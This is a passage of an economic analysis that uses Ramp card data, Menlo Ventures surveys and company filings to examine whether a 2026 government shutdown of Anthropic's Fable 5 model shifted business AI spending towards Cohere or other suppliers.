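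The best monthly data on paying customers comes from Ramp, whose cards and software American businesses use to manage expenses. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimates shares of spending and usage once a year. For its latest study, it surveyed nearly 400 American business decision-makers between 8 and 26 September, 岳 (2026) reported in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Anthropic's accounts cover its customers worldwide but give revenue, not market share.

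### How many businesses paid Anthropic

The Ramp AI Index uses anonymised card and invoice payments from more than 70,000 US businesses, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*. It counts a business as a customer of every AI supplier the business pays in a given month. Ramp changed its method when it released the May data, so earlier figures aren't comparable with later ones. Under the old method, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, with 34.4% of businesses to OpenAI's 32.3% (Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026).

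| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Change in points | Businesses paying OpenAI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% | −0.1 |
| June | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% | −0.1 |
| July | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% | +0.2 |
| August | 43.8% | +0.3 | 39.8% | +0.1 |
| September (calculated) | 43.7% | −0.1 | 40.6% | +0.8 |
| October | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% | 0.0 |

The June figures are from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. The October figures are from Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The September figures are October's levels minus October's changes. The small fall they show for Anthropic may only reflect late payments that Ramp added to its records.

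Cancellations prompted by the shutdown would first show in July, because a business that paid Anthropic on 3 June and cancelled on the 13th would still count as a June customer. Anthropic had a net gain of 1.1 percentage points in July, or about 770 businesses in a sample of 70,000. A hundred businesses could still have left because of the shutdown if 870 others joined.

Anthropic's gains shrank from 2.5 points in May to 0.3 in August. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that growth in AI adoption was slowing in general, which explains this better than large numbers of customers leaving Anthropic. Those customers would have had to go somewhere, and OpenAI gained only about 0.3 points between May and August. The shutdown could still have put off some new customers.

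None of Ramp's monthly updates for May through August or for October mentions Cohere. Even if all of Cohere's 300 reported customers used Ramp, they would make up only 0.4% of its sample.

### What Ramp's data leaves out

Most of Cohere's likely customers don't use Ramp. A German ministry doesn't pay suppliers with an American expense card, and a large bank that runs Command on its own servers probably pays through its own purchasing system. Ramp's records may also list businesses that buy Claude through Amazon's cloud as Amazon customers rather than Anthropic customers. That could leave out many of Anthropic's sales, about 47% of which came through partners such as Amazon and Google in 2025 (东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*, 2026).

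The index also gives a ten-person start-up the same weight as a firm that spends millions. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the median firm in the top 1% spent about $10,200. If ten of the biggest spenders had moved half their work from Anthropic to another supplier, the share of businesses paying Anthropic would not have changed.

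The index's September result was that more than half of the American businesses that use Ramp were paying for AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) overstates this result by describing it as more than half of "all businesses."

### Kharazian's prediction

Kharazian said in June that the dispute with Washington would "probably boost" Anthropic, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic's latest feud with the Trump admin may actually help it* (2026). The article argued that the order seemed to confirm how powerful Mythos was. Anthropic's sales to businesses had also kept growing after the government declared it a supply-chain risk in March. Kharazian made this prediction even though he had published a list of reasons to be pessimistic about the company in May.

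He was right about the direction, since Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 3.8 points between May and October. But it was already rising before the order, and it rose more slowly afterward. If the dispute had given Anthropic a large boost, Anthropic should have done better in June or July than in May. Other news could also have attracted customers. *Anthropic Tops OpenAI In Business AI Spending Despite Trump Feud* notes that Anthropic had raised $65 billion in late May and filed for a stock market listing in June.

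Businesses did not use Fable 5 heavily after it returned on 1 July, which also suggests that the model's fearsome reputation did not give Anthropic a boost. A month later, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. These figures come from a slightly more technical group of firms than Ramp's main index covers, so Ramp thinks typical businesses used Fable 5 even less. Willison (2026) reproduces Ramp's breakdown for July, in which businesses spent three and a half times as much on the older Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5.

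Ramp blames Fable 5's price, which was about twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some firms may instead have avoided Fable 5 because the government had switched it off, and payment data can't separate the two motives. Price is the simpler explanation, because a firm worried about another government order would also have had reason to avoid GPT-5.6 Sol. Either way, few businesses seem to have depended on Fable 5 enough to switch suppliers when it became unavailable.

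### Anthropic's sales before and after June

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an investor document filed on 2 November, added third-quarter results. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue was $11.6 billion from April to June and $17 billion from July to September. Growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

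Anthropic's growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Growth of 144% to $11.6 billion in the second quarter implies about $4.8 billion in the first, so revenue rose by roughly $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Although the second quarter had the larger increase, the shutdown fell almost entirely in its last 19 days, so any loss of customers would mostly have reduced revenue in the third.

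Anthropic attributed part of the slowdown to price cuts and discounts, which took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue. Adding that back would raise growth from 47% to about 52%, leaving most of the slowdown unexplained. Losing customers could account for some of the rest, but so could a quieter August or the difficulty of repeating an extraordinary quarter. If customers worth 1% of revenue had left in June, third-quarter revenue would have been about $170 million lower and growth about 1.5 points lower, a difference too small to identify in these figures. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* makes a similar objection to using Anthropic's annualised revenue to judge the effect of a nineteen-day suspension.

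Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, as costs grew faster than revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to expensive computing power that Anthropic bought at short notice. The loss is not a sign of lost customers, because a company that has to rent extra computing at high prices probably has more demand than it planned for.

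Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes towards the company could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The reported warning concerns what might happen and gives no amount for sales lost in June. Companies also list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's list includes catastrophic or existential danger to humanity from its own technology, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. The warning about government actions is therefore weak evidence that customers had left.

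### Shares of spending and usage

Menlo Ventures estimates how businesses divide their spending on API access to language models:

| Supplier | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| Everyone else (calculated) | 12% | 5% |

The table's last row combines Cohere's API sales with those of Mistral, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers. The table may not include Cohere's private deployments, which bring in most of its revenue.

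Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has a motive to present the company's position favourably, but Anthropic's accounts support the direction of Menlo's result. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, while Menlo estimates that total business spending on using AI grew 5.4 times. The annual comparison can't isolate the effect of the shutdown, since about nine months of the year came before it, but it does rule out a loss large enough to cancel the earlier gains.

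Menlo mostly credits better models, and software development in particular. Spending on the big AI labs' coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Cohere is weak in coding, so it was poorly placed to win much of that money, with or without the June order.

Open-source models, which in Menlo's study include open-weight ones, rose from 11% to 19% of the tokens used by American businesses, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4% over the same year. By 岳's account of the study, a million tokens cost about $0.13 on these models and $0.70 on closed ones, so a business can move a lot of work to them and barely change how its budget is divided.

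### Who gained

Chinese developers gained the most from this shift to open models. They took 89% of American business spending on open-source models, including 61% for Moonshot AI's Kimi, 15% for DeepSeek and 11% for GLM. Open models receive 4% of all model spending, so Chinese developers have about 3.6% of the total and Kimi alone has about 2.4%. Meta's Llama had 7% of the open-source category. That leaves about 4% of the category, or less than 0.2% of all model spending, for every other open model, including Command A+ if Menlo counted it as open.

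The shutdown doesn't seem to have sped up the move towards Chinese models, which is more likely due to price. Ramp tracks the move roughly by counting customers of platforms that offer many models, including Chinese ones. The share of AI-buying businesses using these platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June and 6.4% in August, which is about 0.26 points a month before the end of June and 0.3 points a month after it.

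SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, has had the fastest recent growth in adoption among American suppliers. Ramp, which called it xAI in its July data, found that it reached 4% of businesses that month, after its best month in a year, and 6.3% in October. Some of the July growth could have come from worried Anthropic customers. But nearly all the growth after July came in October, and a buyer who wanted protection from the US government would have been unlikely to choose another American company. Kharazian attributes the growth to SpaceXAI's coding product, a popular consumer agent and its large supply of computing power.

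OpenAI was the obvious alternative for anyone who wanted a model as strong as Fable 5, but it gained only 1.1 points of adoption between May and October. Most of that came in September, too late to link easily to a shutdown that had ended on 1 July. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, more than half of it from businesses, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in the November issue of *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. OpenAI does better on a different measure. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 162 enterprises named their main platform for running agents:

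- 53 chose OpenAI (33%)
- 39 chose Google (24%)
- 18 chose Anthropic (11%)
- 52 chose another supplier or none of these three.

Pineau said callers were asking Cohere about this kind of software, so this market is more relevant to North than coding is. The survey suggests that Anthropic's lead in models doesn't extend to it. But one month's results can't show whether Anthropic lost market share after June, and nobody has published North's share.

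No sales figures are available for Mistral, the best-known European alternative. It won the French civil service roll-out in June, and in October it launched Large 4, a model that Rike and Buchanan (2026), in the October issue of *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, judged equal to Chinese ones. A stronger model should help Mistral compete for customers who wanted a European supplier, but it isn't evidence that they switched. Augure, the Toronto company that also reported more enquiries in June, has not published figures showing whether those enquiries led to sales.

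A shift in AI spending toward customer service might eventually help Cohere. In October, customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian expects this work to go more to fast, cheap models than to the strongest ones. Cohere's model is fast, but so are many free competing models. Kharazian's report doesn't break the spending down by supplier.

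### Adding a supplier without leaving Anthropic

Many businesses already bought from more than one AI company. In October, 44.8% of businesses in Ramp's index paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both. That is nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers in the sample.

Users of Chinese and other open models are even less likely to have left Anthropic. Among businesses that used the multi-model platforms in June, 93.2% also paid Anthropic and 85.8% paid OpenAI. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the typical AI-buying business. These firms were adding cheaper models for some of their work and spending more overall. Ramp also found that the heaviest spenders bought several leading models along with specialised products.

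If Pineau's callers diversified in this way, the index would show no change for Anthropic. The steady number of businesses paying Anthropic is therefore good evidence that customers did not leave in large numbers, but hardly any evidence that they didn't buy a second system.

A supplier can still lose revenue if a customer adds a second supplier and moves work to it. Anthropic's share of spending rose over the year, so any such losses were smaller than its gains elsewhere.

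### Buyers outside the United States

The June order singled out foreigners, so a shift away from Anthropic is most likely among foreign customers, but they are also the customers we know least about. According to the filing, about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. A comparable figure for the third quarter of 2026 would show whether that share had fallen since the order. No known survey asked the same foreign buyers about their suppliers before and after June.

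If a third of Anthropic's revenue still came from abroad in the third quarter, foreign customers were paying it about $5.7 billion a quarter, or $23 billion a year. If 1% of that spending had moved to Cohere, it would have added about $230 million a year to Cohere's revenue. But Cohere's estimated ARR grew by only about $158 million in the first nine months of 2026, from all customers. So either very little foreign spending moved to Cohere, or it moved after September.

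Foreign customers could also have switched to Mistral or a Chinese model, or returned to Anthropic. European leaders had tried to regain access to Anthropic's models in June.

### How small Cohere is next to its rivals

Benjamin Todd, a writer who scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Their reported third-quarter revenues, $17 billion and $10 billion, come to $108 billion a year, so Todd's figure is about right. Cohere's estimated ARR was $398 million at the end of September. The table compares that figure, and some smaller ones, with the $100 billion:

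| Cohere's income | Amount per year | Compared with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All its estimated ARR | $398 million | 0.4% |
| Estimated growth in the year to September | $248 million | 0.25% |
| 100 new customers at $870,000 each | $87 million | 0.09% |
| 12 new customers at $870,000 each | $10 million | 0.01% |

The $870,000 is a rough estimate of what Cohere's newer customers pay on average. A hundred customers at that price would provide more than a fifth of Cohere's ARR, but less than a thousandth of what OpenAI and Anthropic take in.

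Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, or $21.6 billion annualised. That averages about $235 million of new annualised revenue a day, roughly what Cohere gained in a year.

Cohere probably lost market share even though it grew quickly. Menlo estimates that businesses spent $33 billion on using AI in 2025 and were spending at a rate of $177 billion a year in September 2026. Cohere's estimated ARR equaled about 0.45% of the first figure and 0.2% of the second. The market grew about twice as fast as Cohere, though the comparison is loose because Menlo may not count all of Cohere's income.

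Published market data is too coarse to show changes of this size. A tenth of a point in the Ramp index is about 70 businesses, and Ramp covers few of the foreign and public-sector buyers that Cohere is targeting. Menlo rounds market shares to the nearest percent, and 1% of the $177 billion is more than four times Cohere's ARR, so Cohere could double its sales without changing Menlo's percentages.
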